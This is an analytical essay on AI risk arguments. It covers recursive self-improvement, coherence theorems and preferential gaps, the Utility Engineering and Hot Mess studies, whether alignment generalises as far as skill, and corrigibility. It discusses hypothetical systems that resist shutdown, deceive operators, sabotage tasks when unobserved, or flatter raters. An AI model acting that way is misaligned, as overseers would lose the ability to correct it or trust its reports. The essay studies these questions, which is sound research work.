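We would expect Byrnes's loop to appear first in mathematics, since proof assistants can do the selecting. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Many came with Lean proofs, and OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors. The manuscripts are impressive evidence of generation but much weaker evidence of discernment, since Lean verified many of the results. Lean can't determine whether a theorem is interesting, or whether the formal statement means what its author intended. The collection would be better evidence of the whole loop if the model's later results depended on its earlier ones.

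The laboratories also publish measures of how much research their models do. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People supervise the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had built an automated research intern, which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and according to Help Net Security, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention.

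*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) reports a less favorable result from an outside test, in which agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the view that models now carry out research better than they judge it.

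Byrnes's statement from January 2025 therefore needs some revision. Generation has improved greatly and accumulation has begun, but in most successful examples people or automatic checks still do much of the selecting. The best evidence comes from areas with reliable outside judges. This is some reason to doubt that current systems could quickly extend themselves into many fields without help, though the researchers tested models older than the most capable ones of late 2026.

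### Whether the feedback would sustain itself

AI systems that depend on human judgement could still speed up AI research, which is the first of Pope's two routes. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham and co-authors (2026) ask when this would lead to a self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems would be enough to make progress accelerate even if human labour, training compute and other outside inputs stopped growing. They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the extreme case in which capability would become infinite in finite time.

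AI progress might not accelerate even if AI systems did all the research. As a simplified example, suppose every doubling of their capability doubles the amount of research they do per month. If each successive doubling requires three times as much research as the last, it takes 1.5 times as long, so doublings that start at 12 months stretch to 18 and then 27. If each one requires only 1.5 times as much research, the intervals shrink from 12 months to 9 and then to just under 7, and infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

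No physical system would reach infinite capability at a finite date, and Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) helps to explain why. The time for each trip around the feedback loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero, but training a model and running experiments on it both take time. If the loop always took at least three months, capability couldn't become infinite by any date. It could still grow faster than exponentially if each trip brought a larger proportional gain than the last. Ord thinks people have neglected this possibility, which would be fast enough to cause trouble for supervisors.

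Nobody knows which case describes the present. In METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), two members of Cunningham's group write that the most uncertain quantity is how much an improvement in models speeds up the search for better algorithms. An acceleration could fade because data, computing power or experiments run short, or because the gains apply only to research and development. They find none of the evidence for these limits overwhelming, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their own estimates are very loose, and they ask the laboratories to release more data.

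Anthropic's 26% isn't enough to work out the missing number. If Claude did its share of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would go only about 35% faster. The real effect could be larger, because AI systems may also run experiments that nobody would otherwise have tried, or smaller, if people spend a lot of time checking the results.

### Findings that would show the loop present or blocked

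The most direct test would leave a model to learn without its trainers. Researchers would give an agent a library and several months of running time in a field without a proof assistant or any other automatic grader, and nobody would correct it. Every few weeks, they would give its notes to a fresh copy of the same model and ask experts to compare that copy's work with that of a copy without notes. A steadily growing advantage on previously unsolved problems would be strong evidence that the full loop was present, especially if it appeared in several unrelated fields. If the advantage levelled off after the first few weeks, the loop would be blocked somewhere.

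Researchers should be able to tell where the agent's learning failed by reading its notes. A rising share of false entries would mean that the agent's judgement was too weak to support further learning. If the notes were accurate but trivial, the agent would be failing to generate good ideas. Researchers could also test the agent's judgement directly by mixing sound and unsound proposals into its work and counting how many of each it kept. An agent that still kept one in ten unsound proposals after a large increase in capability would be a poor candidate for the kind of sharp left turn Byrnes describes.

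New results in mathematics and programming deserve less weight as evidence than equally impressive results in fields where answers can't be checked automatically. If models kept learning only where people had built such checks, their abilities would spread roughly as fast as people could build more, and developers would have some control over the order. A model that learned in a checked field and then taught itself just as well in an unchecked one would be much more worrying. A proof that a learner can keep improving its own judgement without outside evidence would also be much more worrying, provided that its conditions were realistic. A proof that errors in the learner's initial judgement must eventually dominate would be correspondingly reassuring.

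To test AI-led research, a laboratory could keep its staff and computing power fixed, replace its AI assistants with newer models, and record how long each further gain in capability took. If each gain took less time than the last over several generations of models, that would show the feedback was strong enough to sustain an acceleration, at least for a while. If each gain kept taking longer even after models led nearly all the research, automation alone wouldn't be enough to sustain an acceleration, and the laboratory would still depend on more hardware or people.

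## Testing whether more capable systems pursue goals more consistently

A system that keeps learning without its trainers could become extremely skilled and still have no aim that lasts from one task to the next. In Soares's scenario, the system resists shutdown and deceives its operators to serve a goal, so it must keep that goal long enough to act on it. A system whose aims changed with the wording of each request could still do great damage, but it would be unlikely to override its restraints in the organised way he describes.

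### The argument from money pumps

According to an old argument, greater capability makes an agent more consistent. An inconsistent agent might prefer an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and be willing to pay 1 coin for any swap it prefers. If it starts with an apple, it will pay 1 coin to swap the apple for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It then has an apple again and 3 fewer coins. Philosophers call this a money pump, and a trader could repeat it until the agent had no coins left.

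Many writers on AI safety have concluded from such cases that a very capable agent would act as if it were maximising expected utility, because inconsistent preferences waste resources and such an agent wouldn't waste them. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and expected utility is the average of those numbers weighted by probability. A coin toss between outcomes worth 10 and 0 has an expected utility of 5. Such an agent would steer towards outcomes with high numbers, so it would usually have the incentive to stay switched on that Soares describes.

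The usual mathematical support is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. It concerns preferences over lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities. We can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z. The fruit-swapping agent breaks this condition.
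- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 30% chance of X to a 30% chance of Y when the other 70% brings the same result either way.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y and some other gamble between them is worse.

Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, points out that this theorem establishes what follows if an agent meets the conditions, but leaves open whether an agent that violates them loses money. He finds the same gap in the other theorems people cite. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain beliefs and not preferences. The complete class theorem deals with self-defeating strategies, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson has devised money pumps for all four conditions,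 but three of them work only on an agent whose preferences are already complete.

A lot therefore depends on completeness, and Thornley thinks an agent could be capable without having complete preferences. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollars and someone adds a dollar to one, you would prefer that pot. But you might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none if someone added a dollar to the egg. Thornley calls this a preferential gap.

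The preferences of an agent with gaps permit a money pump but don't force the agent into one. The agent could swap the egg and the dollar for the album, then swap the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. Thornley suggests a rule that prevents this: never choose anything worse than an option you have already turned down. Having given up the egg with the dollar, the agent would refuse the egg without it. He proves that an agent can always follow this rule without acting against its preferences, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

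An agent with a preferential gap between staying on and being shut down wouldn't have to give up anything to stay on. So Soares's prediction that a capable system will stop accepting shutdown doesn't follow just from the fact that capable systems avoid waste.

Some readers replied that Thornley's definition of a coherence theorem is too strict. Yudkowsky uses the term loosely, for any result showing that an agent must be consistent in a certain way to avoid defeating its own purposes in a certain way. Several theorems fit that description. This is a fair defence of the term, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the argument, because Thornley's agent with gaps isn't defeating its own purposes either.

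Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had earlier objected that maximising expected utility need not look like pursuing a goal. For example, a robot that twitches forever is maximising the amount of twitching. One can exclude this case by allowing the agent to value only how things end up, and not the twitches along the way. John Wentworth's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024) makes this restriction for a small world where every action has one certain result.

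Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that there is still a pressure towards goals. This claim is weaker than a theorem but more plausible. The strength of the pressure would depend on how often inconsistency lowers a system's score in training. For example, a language model that spends an hour rewriting a program and another hour undoing its changes will fail the task, and gradient descent will make that behaviour less likely. We should therefore expect training on long tasks to produce consistency within a task. There is much less reason to expect consistency between tasks, because a model can pursue incompatible goals on two tasks without lowering its score on either.

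### Consistent answers about 500 outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for this kind of consistency in real models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They then required 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time. They asked each question repeatedly, with the options in both orders, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.

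Next they fitted a utility function to the choices. In their version, the utility of an outcome varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with a variance of σ². The model's chance of choosing x over y then depends on d, the gap between the two averages, and s, the combined spread:

$$\Pr(\text{x over y}) = \Phi(d/s), \qquad d = \mu_x - \mu_y, \qquad s^2 = \sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2$$

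Here Φ is the cumulative bell curve. If x averages 1 and y averages 0, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should pick x about 84% of the time. If one set of numbers accounts for nearly all the choices, the model's preferences have a single underlying order.

The fit improved steadily with scale. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences, like those of the fruit-swapping agent, in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%. More capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average of its possible results, even when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves. One such case compared a party's victory in an election with the victories of its individual candidates.

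In another test, the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with their own highest utility a little over 60% of the time. More capable models were also less favourable to futures in which their strong preferences had been reversed. Soares would expect that attitude, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that current models actually resist such changes. By retraining a model, they could move its ranking towards that of a simulated citizens' assembly. Consistency therefore doesn't seem to come with any particular set of values. (Some of the values they found were unwelcome: GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American ones.)

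Mazeika and colleagues found that larger language models answer questions about their preferences more consistently. This is narrower than their conclusion that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense. Some of the improvement may be comprehension, since a model that only half understands 500 descriptions can't rank them consistently. Different models' rankings also became more alike as the models improved, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to shared training data. A model could learn a ranking from human text and reproduce it without acting on it.

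The method can also make inconsistency look like indifference. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome is labelled A, picks each outcome half the time when the researchers pool both orders. The analysis treats it as having no preference, even though its choice reverses whenever the options swap places. The researchers pooled the orders to average out framing effects, but a system whose choices depend on framing would have trouble pursuing a goal.

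The 60% figure is the most relevant to a sharp left turn because it connects the rankings to choices a model makes in its own words. It is well above chance, but anyone using the rankings to predict the largest models' choices would still be wrong more than a third of the time. Naming a painting also doesn't show that a model would spend a week trying to save it.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

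Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences. Suppose a model answers the same question 30 times and is usually wrong. If it gives the same wrong answer each time, it has a steady tendency towards something its developers didn't want. If its wrong answers are scattered, it has no such tendency. Statisticians separate the two with a standard formula:

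$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the target and the model's average answer, and variance is how widely the answers spread around that average. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance, added up over a set of questions:

$$\text{Error-incoherence} = \frac{\sum_i \text{Variance}_i}{\sum_i \text{Error}_i}$$

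A score of 0 means that every mistake is consistent, while a score of 1 means that every mistake is a deviation from a correct average. Hägele and colleagues compare consistent failures to the pursuit of a wrong goal and inconsistent failures to industrial accidents. They wanted to know which kind would dominate as models became more capable.

The experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, all from 2025, with at least 30 samples for each question. The tasks included questions from MMLU and from GPQA, a multiple-choice science exam; real software repairs from SWE-bench; and questions about the models' attitudes to things like being disconnected. Sonnet 4's answer to one question about disconnection changed with almost every sample.

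The main finding is that error-incoherence rises as a model reasons for longer or takes more actions. This held for every model and every type of task. Because harder questions lead to longer reasoning, the researchers also compared the shorter half of the attempts at each question with the longer half. The longer attempts were about as accurate but considerably more incoherent. However, telling a model to reason for longer slightly lowered error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4, perhaps because models with a larger reasoning budget correct more of their mistakes.

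Averaging several attempts helped much more. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, while the bias stayed the same. If a model's squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0.3, its error-incoherence is 75%. Averaging ten attempts cuts the variance to 0.03 and the error-incoherence to about 23%. But an agent often can't average ten attempts at something irreversible, such as sending an email or deleting a database.

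The results for model size were mixed. On easy questions, errors were more consistent in the larger Qwen3 models than in the smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern, but Meta's Llama 3 models didn't show the rise on the hardest MMLU questions.

Two further experiments suggested that consistency falls with capability. In one, Hägele and colleagues trained very small transformers, with between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance, meaning that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably. The other was a 2023 survey in which five people ranked 60 animals, humans, organisations and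 AI models by intelligence and six others ranked them by coherence. The second group tended to give lower coherence rankings to the entities that the first group considered smarter.

### What the ratio measures

It helps to work the measure out for one software test that a model passes with probability p. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the target is 1 and the model's average result is p. The error is then 1 − p, the squared bias is (1 − p)², and the variance is p(1 − p). Dividing the variance by the error leaves p, so error-incoherence is simply the pass rate:

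| Pass rate | Error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 20% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

A model that improves from the first row to the last has become much more reliable, and its error-incoherence has more than quadrupled. Meanwhile, a model that fails the test in 30 completely different ways scores 0, because the only thing recorded is that it failed. (The multiple-choice tasks don't have this second problem, since they distinguish one wrong answer from another.)

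Hägele and colleagues used this calculation for the software repairs, but they summed it over many tests, which changes its behaviour. The total becomes an average of the pass rates in which tests count for more the more often the model fails them:

$$\frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{\sum_j (1-p_j)}$$

Two models can both pass 90% of the time across ten tests but differ in error-incoherence. A model that passes each test nine times out of ten has an error-incoherence of 90%, while one that always passes nine tests and always fails the tenth has an error-incoherence of 0. The summed measure therefore shows whether failures are concentrated in a few tests, which the overall pass rate does not.

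Error-incoherence can also fall as a model improves. A model that passes one test half the time and never passes another has an error-incoherence of about 17%. This drops to 0 if the model improves until it always passes the first test, but rises to 50% if it instead starts passing the second test half the time. The overall pass rate increases by the same amount in both cases.

This may explain much of the mixed results with size. On easy questions, a larger model often succeeds reliably where a smaller one succeeded only occasionally, and its remaining errors are ones it always makes. On hard questions, it occasionally succeeds where the smaller one always failed. Both changes would alter error-incoherence even if the larger model pursued goals just as steadily as the smaller one. The finding about long reasoning is harder to explain this way. Models are less accurate on the questions that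 make them reason longest, so on a single test we would expect error-incoherence to be lower on those questions, but it is higher.

### The critics and the authors' answers

The fullest criticism is RobertM's *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), on LessWrong. RobertM objects that the word "incoherent" suggests a confused agent, when the measure is only a ratio. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be almost entirely "incoherent" yet almost perfect at its task, while a broken model that gives one answer to everything would count as fully coherent. He also thinks the experiments on model size tend to count against the paper's emphasis, since error-incoherence fell or stayed level in most of them. And he argues that a tiny network that fails to imitate an optimiser lacks the ability to do so, and that this failure is no evidence about whether it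 would pursue a wrong goal if it could.

He is equally unimpressed by a theoretical argument in the paper that systems which optimise a fixed objective make up a vanishingly small part of all possible dynamical systems. The rebuttal, which he let Claude Opus 4.5 write, is that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, yet developers have built those because training doesn't pick systems at random.

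Hägele and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. One of them replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name, and agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the results mean for alignment. They revised both the paper and their blog post, which now describes the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent and calls the effect of long reasoning their most robust finding. *From drift to hot mess failures*, a later LessWrong post, adopts the narrower meaning and proposes an evaluation of variance in long tasks.

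But one author also defended the broader approach, pointing out that two of the three kinds of experiment on intelligence, the survey and the tiny optimisers, showed a clear positive relationship. He argued that measured trends are a better guide to superintelligent systems than thought experiments, just as scaling laws have been a better guide to loss. That comparison would be more persuasive if the evidence came from a wide range of large models, but the two clearest trends come from the opinions of eleven people and from networks far smaller than any useful language model.

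Other critics attacked the finding about long reasoning, which has better evidence behind it. One argued that splitting the attempts at each question by length doesn't fully control for the nature of the question. There may be a short plausible argument for only one or two of the answers, but a long one for nearly any of them. Longer attempts would then vary more, whichever model produced them. This seems quite possible for multiple-choice questions, though less obviously so for software repairs.

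Another critic thinks the measure mixes at least three kinds of failure. An agent may lose track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for the information that would have shown an action to be dangerous. Or it may have everything it needs and choose badly because its values are wrong. The critic expects lost instructions to cause most of the measure's rise with length, and suggests testing this by repeating the relevant instruction just before the decision to see whether the failure disappears. Nobody seems to have published the results of such a test on the paper's data.

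Deception is a more serious difficulty. RobertM complained that the paper largely assumes systems are not deceptive, and the author replied that a deceptive system would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its failures would count as bias. That is true only if the measurements include situations where the system misbehaves. Suppose a system sabotages one in twenty attempts at a software repair, choosing times when it thinks nobody will check. It passes 95% of the time, so its error-incoherence on that test is 95%, even though every failure is deliberate.

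Hägele and colleagues believe that their tasks had well-specified targets, but they worry that bias would come to dominate if developers trained capable models towards badly chosen ones. They therefore recommend more research on reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its developers wanted.

The ratio still has some bearing on the sharp left turn, as David Johnston argued in a comment on RobertM's post. If skill generalises much further than alignment, a capable system in a new situation should pursue the wrong thing competently, and so fail consistently. We would expect scattered failures if its skill and alignment were both a little unreliable. This seems right, but the evidence is weak, because models far from a sharp left turn would make scattered errors whether or not one was coming.

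### Longer tasks and scattered errors

The finding that errors become less consistent over long tasks is compatible with the growth of METR's time horizons from minutes to at least 16 hours in about three years. A model does have to stay on its goal to complete a day's work, but time horizons depend on the amount of error, whereas error-incoherence depends on what kind of error it is.

Suppose a model has an error of 0.40 on some set of tasks, half of it due to variance, and its successor has an error of 0.04, three quarters of it due to variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 75%, but the error due to variance has fallen from 0.20 to 0.03, so the successor is far more consistent.

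For the sharp left turn, the total number of mistakes a system makes matters more than the share that are consistent. A system can carry out a long plan if it makes few enough mistakes to finish or can recover from the ones it makes. Growing time horizons are therefore good evidence that models are acquiring the steadiness that Soares's scenario requires. This steadiness will probably keep increasing even if it isn't a natural by-product of intelligence, because customers want agents that can be left alone with a project and developers are working hard to provide them.

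However, the testers set the goals in METR's tasks. A model that works on an assigned problem for 16 hours can keep pursuing a goal, but it may have no goal that outlasts the assignment. We would also expect this from the argument about training pressure. The main evidence for longer-lasting goals comes from *Utility Engineering*, and it consists of stated preferences.

### Experiments on lasting goals

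Researchers could test whether models have goals that persist between tasks by examining the effects of their failures. They would give an agent several hundred long, unrelated assignments, run each one many times, and record what the agent brought about when it departed from its instructions. If departures in programming, bookkeeping and laboratory planning kept producing the same side effects, such as extra access or fewer interruptions, and did so more often in more capable models, that would make a sharp left turn considerably more likely. If the departures still showed no common pattern as time horizons grew to weeks, it would become less likely. Some assignments would have to appear unmonitored, because a deceptive system could otherwise seem merely unreliable.

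Researchers could test a model's preferences more strictly by seeing what it would give up to act on them. During a task, they might let the model bring about an outcome it says it prefers, but only if it accepts a lower score. The findings of Mazeika and colleagues would deserve much more weight if the model's stated ranking predicted what it would sacrifice, even when researchers reworded the choice or reversed the options. If the ranking had no effect on what the model did, the findings would mostly describe how it talks.

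Another useful test would be to remind an agent of instructions it has forgotten. If this eliminated most of its scattered errors, poor memory would be the main cause of its inconsistency. Improving its memory might then produce an abrupt general change by making the agent much more consistent in many kinds of task at once.

A new coherence theorem would matter if it addressed completeness, the assumption that agents have no preferential gaps. A proof that agents with such gaps must perform worse on realistic long tasks would answer Thornley's objection and strengthen the case that capable systems come to resist shutdown. A proof that these agents can perform just as well would weaken that case only modestly until someone had trained a capable agent that kept its gaps.

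## Judging the arguments on whether goals generalise as far as skills

A system that pursues one goal consistently is only as safe as that goal. Suppose a laboratory trains an assistant to be honest by having people check its answers for a year and reward the ones they find truthful. The assistant then learns to do research alone and reports results that nobody at the laboratory can easily check. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect its skill to carry over to the new work but its honesty to fail. Other researchers think honesty should carry over at least as well as skill.

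### Yudkowsky's argument in premises

The argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* needs four premises:

1. Reality corrects false beliefs and failed plans everywhere, inside training and outside it.
2. Training constrains a goal only in the situations that trainers score, and many different goals earn the same score there.
3. Outside training, nothing pushes a goal that merely matched the score towards the one the trainers intended.
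4. Training doesn't usually produce the intended goal to begin with.

The premise about reality is mostly right. If the assistant wrongly believes that a catalyst works at 40 degrees, its experiment fails. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, an essay written at the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a model that has picked up a bad habit of guessing that answers to logarithm problems start with 2. When the model's simulation of a bridge in a storm goes wrong, it finds the error and learns to ignore the habit without help from its trainers. But this works only if the model can still think clearly enough to see what went wrong, and if evidence of the error arrives soon enough, whereas a wrong theory of economic growth might survive for decades.

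Several goals can also fit the same training. Our assistant might want to tell people the truth, or it might want to say whatever they will judge to be true. The two goals produce the same answers wherever the raters judge correctly. Trainers also can't safely test the situations that matter most, such as one where the assistant could take over the laboratory's computers. But the number of goals that fit is weak evidence about which one training will produce. Infinitely many wrong rules of arithmetic fit any finite list of sums, yet networks often learn the right rule.

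The claim that nothing corrects a goal outside training is too strong. People can keep watching the assistant and retrain it. The assistant might also correct itself because it wants to have the values its trainers intended. The Goodfire essay accepts this possibility but replies that trainers would have to instil that desire cleanly enough for it to dominate the others. Without that desire, an assistant that examines its own desires can judge them only by its current values. If it notices that it likes making people dependent on it, it might give up that desire, or keep it and give up being nice. So the claim holds for a system that learns unsupervised and has no wish to be corrected.

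Most of the disagreement is about whether training produces the intended goal. Yudkowsky argues that raters make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learns their judgements perfectly also learns their mistakes. The Goodfire essay goes further, arguing that training may select against good values, because an honest assistant would sometimes tell its raters things they didn't want to hear and would score worse than one that flattered them. Training mistakes do less harm to skills. If developers accidentally replaced a model's weather data with the Spanish Wikipedia, the model would be worse at recalling weather but would still learn a great deal.

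This is a good reason to expect some mismatch, but it doesn't show how large the mismatch will be. An assistant that slightly values approval might write flattering summaries, or it might invent experimental results. The argument is mainly about which goal training installs. It doesn't establish that honesty works in fewer environments than accurate thinking does, although the slogan "capabilities generalize further than alignment" suggests it does. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* similarly says that models have to behave well for the right reasons before anyone can be confident about situations that nobody can check.

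### The case that goals go further

In *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues that judging an outcome is usually easier than bringing it about. Checking a proof is generally easier than finding one. Young children know what they want, even in situations they have never met, long before they can get it. A person's preferences can therefore cover actions that nobody yet knows how to take. Byrnes, summarising Millidge's and Pope's position, gives the example that most of us have no idea how to make a super-plague but are firmly against making one. Likewise, laboratory staff can want a truthful report of a new drug's side effects without understanding how the drug works.

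Millidge also draws on how developers train language models. Many use a reward model, a network that predicts how people would rate an answer, to score the outputs of the model they are training. The reward model is often a small layer added to a language model, which suggests that the language model has already learned most of what is needed to predict those ratings. People write constantly about what they value, so a network that learns to predict their writing also learns about their values with almost no extra training. A reader of Byrnes's review added that the text includes court rulings, thousands of philosophy books and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions. This text is far more detailed than the crude drives we inherit genetically.

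Finally, Millidge thinks uncertainty is easier to handle for values than for skills. A system that doesn't know whether an action is good can assume it is bad and usually do fine. An assistant unsure whether an omission would mislead its readers can include the missing fact. But it can't complete a difficult experiment just by being cautious.

These are good arguments that a capable system will know what people value, but much weaker arguments that it will act on that knowledge. Soares also expects systems to get better at moral questions, so evidence of moral understanding doesn't help decide between the two views. Millidge admits that he doesn't fully understand how to instil values in the part of a system that acts from trained habit rather than explicit planning.

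Judging work can also be as hard as producing it, or harder. Establishing that a large program has no security holes is much harder than writing the program. Judging whether the assistant's research plan would be good for the world requires predicting its effects, which could take as much skill as devising the plan.

Millidge also concedes that a system could exploit a reward model's mistakes if it optimised directly against that model. The danger grows as the system searches through more options. Suppose the assistant has an internal judge of honesty that wrongly approves one misleading report in 1,000. The judge is very reliable if the assistant drafts a single report. But if the assistant drafts 10,000, half of them misleading, and keeps the approved one that pleases people most, the judge will approve about five misleading drafts on average, and the chance that it approves at least one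 is over 99%. If misleading drafts please people more, the assistant will almost certainly send one. A judge that generalises well to ordinary cases may therefore fail when a more skilled system searches through many outputs for the one that scores best.

### Byrnes's reconciliation

Byrnes thinks the two sides are imagining different amounts of supervision. If a system is robustly motivated to be honest, that motive can guide it through many situations its trainers never considered. But a system that learns on its own keeps changing its ideas, its options and even the concepts it thinks with, and Byrnes asks whether the motive would survive those changes.

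*Value generalisation theory of change* uses the term "model splintering" for one part of this problem, in which a system adopts a new model of the world and its old goals may no longer be well defined. For example, the assistant might discover an explanation of a disease that relies on concepts humans don't have. Any summary that people can follow will leave something out, so the assistant has to decide what it can honestly omit. Its training did not settle this, because its raters understood all the concepts involved in the answers they rated.

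Byrnes considers three grounds for optimism. One is that people might remain part of the learning process and clarify what they want whenever the system discovers something new. This is roughly how people use current models, and people still do much of the selecting in AI-led research. But Byrnes doesn't expect this arrangement to last. He accepts that AI tools might make alignment researchers, say, 50% more productive, but he thinks a tenfold gain would require systems that can learn by themselves, which are the systems whose alignment is in doubt.

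Or a good motive might persist, and the assistant could apply its inventiveness to protein chemistry rather than to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes doesn't know how developers would ensure this, and he regards the outcome as neither safe by default nor doomed. He also worries that obedient problem-solvers wouldn't be enough. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses, and an AI that persuaded them to stop would need better judgement than the people it learned from. Millidge's argument wouldn't cover such a system, because its values couldn't come only from human preferences.

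The last reason is that developers have better tools than Ev, the designer in Byrnes's story who left humans alone for 100,000 years. Developers can look inside a network, and perhaps attach its motivation directly to a concept such as honesty. Byrnes thinks this might work, but he leans pessimistic. The concept would have to remain a good goal through unlimited rounds of new ideas without anyone correcting it, and we have no historical example to judge by. He also mentions avoiding the problem by giving AI systems human-like social drives and accepting whatever they come to value, as we accept that our grandchildren will make up their own minds.

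Theory could help settle this disagreement by clarifying whether a system's concepts stay recognisable as it learns, which goal becomes attached to those concepts during training, and whether a capable agent can keep accepting correction.

### Natural abstractions

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that the structure of the world determines which concepts are useful, so very different learners arrive at the same ones. If he is right, the assistant will still have something close to our concept of honesty after it has far surpassed us in chemistry.

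A small theorem from this line of work shows how the world could force two learners to agree. Take a bath of well-mixed water. One learner has a concept R, the temperature, that it can work out from either half of the bath alone. Another learner has a different concept M, which accounts for everything the halves have in common: once you know M, the state of one half tells you nothing more about the other. Write X₁ and X₂ for the states of the two halves, and f and g for the ways of working out the temperature from each. Then

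$$R = f(X_1) = g(X_2) \ \text{ and } \ X_1 \perp X_2 \mid M \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \text{ is a function of } M$$

where the symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Once M is known, f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent, yet they are always equal. Independent quantities can be always equal only if they don't vary. So M fixes the temperature, and the second learner has our concept whether or not it has a word for it.

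Honesty is a harder case because it can't be learned by examining something like a cupful of water. Soares contrasts truth with diamond, which is carbon atoms in a particular lattice. Judging whether an AI has told the truth requires considering what its operators understood, which translations of its alien concepts would count as manipulation, and what it could honestly leave out. The main evidence for the hypothesis is still that separately trained networks form similar representations, but similar representations of objects or words don't show that learners would agree about human values.

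Even if every capable learner has the concept of honesty, the concept of "what people will judge to be honest" could be just as natural, since anyone who wants to predict people needs both. A proof of the hypothesis would therefore make it much easier for researchers to find the concept of honesty inside the assistant, but it wouldn't show that training had made honesty the assistant's goal.

### Which goals gradient descent favours

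Singular learning theory offers a rough way to compare the two goals, because it balances a solution's loss against its effective complexity. Suppose the raters trust confident reports too readily, so that a system which aims to please them gets an average loss 0.002 lower than an honest one. Suppose also that pleasing them takes a model of their weaknesses, which adds 100 to the effective complexity. With n training examples, the theory favours the pleaser once

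$$0.002\,n > 100 \log n$$

With natural logarithms, the switch happens at about 670,000 examples. Better raters would delay it, to about 7.9 million examples if they cut the pleaser's advantage tenfold. More data of the same quality would bring it closer. Random mistakes by the raters would matter much less, because a system can't learn to exploit unpredictable mistakes.

These numbers are made up. Nobody can yet measure the effective complexity of a goal in a large model, and gradient descent may not follow the theory. The extra complexity could be tiny, because a language model has already learned a lot about human weaknesses from its training text. In that case, the theory would favour the pleaser much sooner.

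A LessWrong post describes another way training could select goals. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of methods that together roughly pursue several aims. The methods that contribute most to the score persist, and some may be more agentic than others, meaning they do more to achieve long-term goals. An agentic method that understood its situation might do well in training whatever it ultimately wanted, so the score would be weak evidence of its goal. This is plausible, but it needs evidence that such methods exist and compete inside real networks.

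### Whether a capable agent can accept correction

If developers could always correct the assistant, a slightly wrong goal would matter much less. Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. Yudkowsky reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would allow its own shutdown without trying to cause it.

Suppose the assistant values finishing its research at 10. If it values being switched off at less than 10, it has a reason to stop people from pressing the button, and if it values it at more than 10, it has a reason to make them press it. At exactly 10 it has no reason to do either, but it also has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into any new system it designs.

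Like Soares, Yudkowsky compares a trained habit of accepting correction to a mistake in arithmetic, and expects the habit to break down on new problems. The comparison holds only if accepting correction is a mistake from the agent's point of view. It need not be a mistake for an agent that is unsure of its goal and treats people as a source of information about it.

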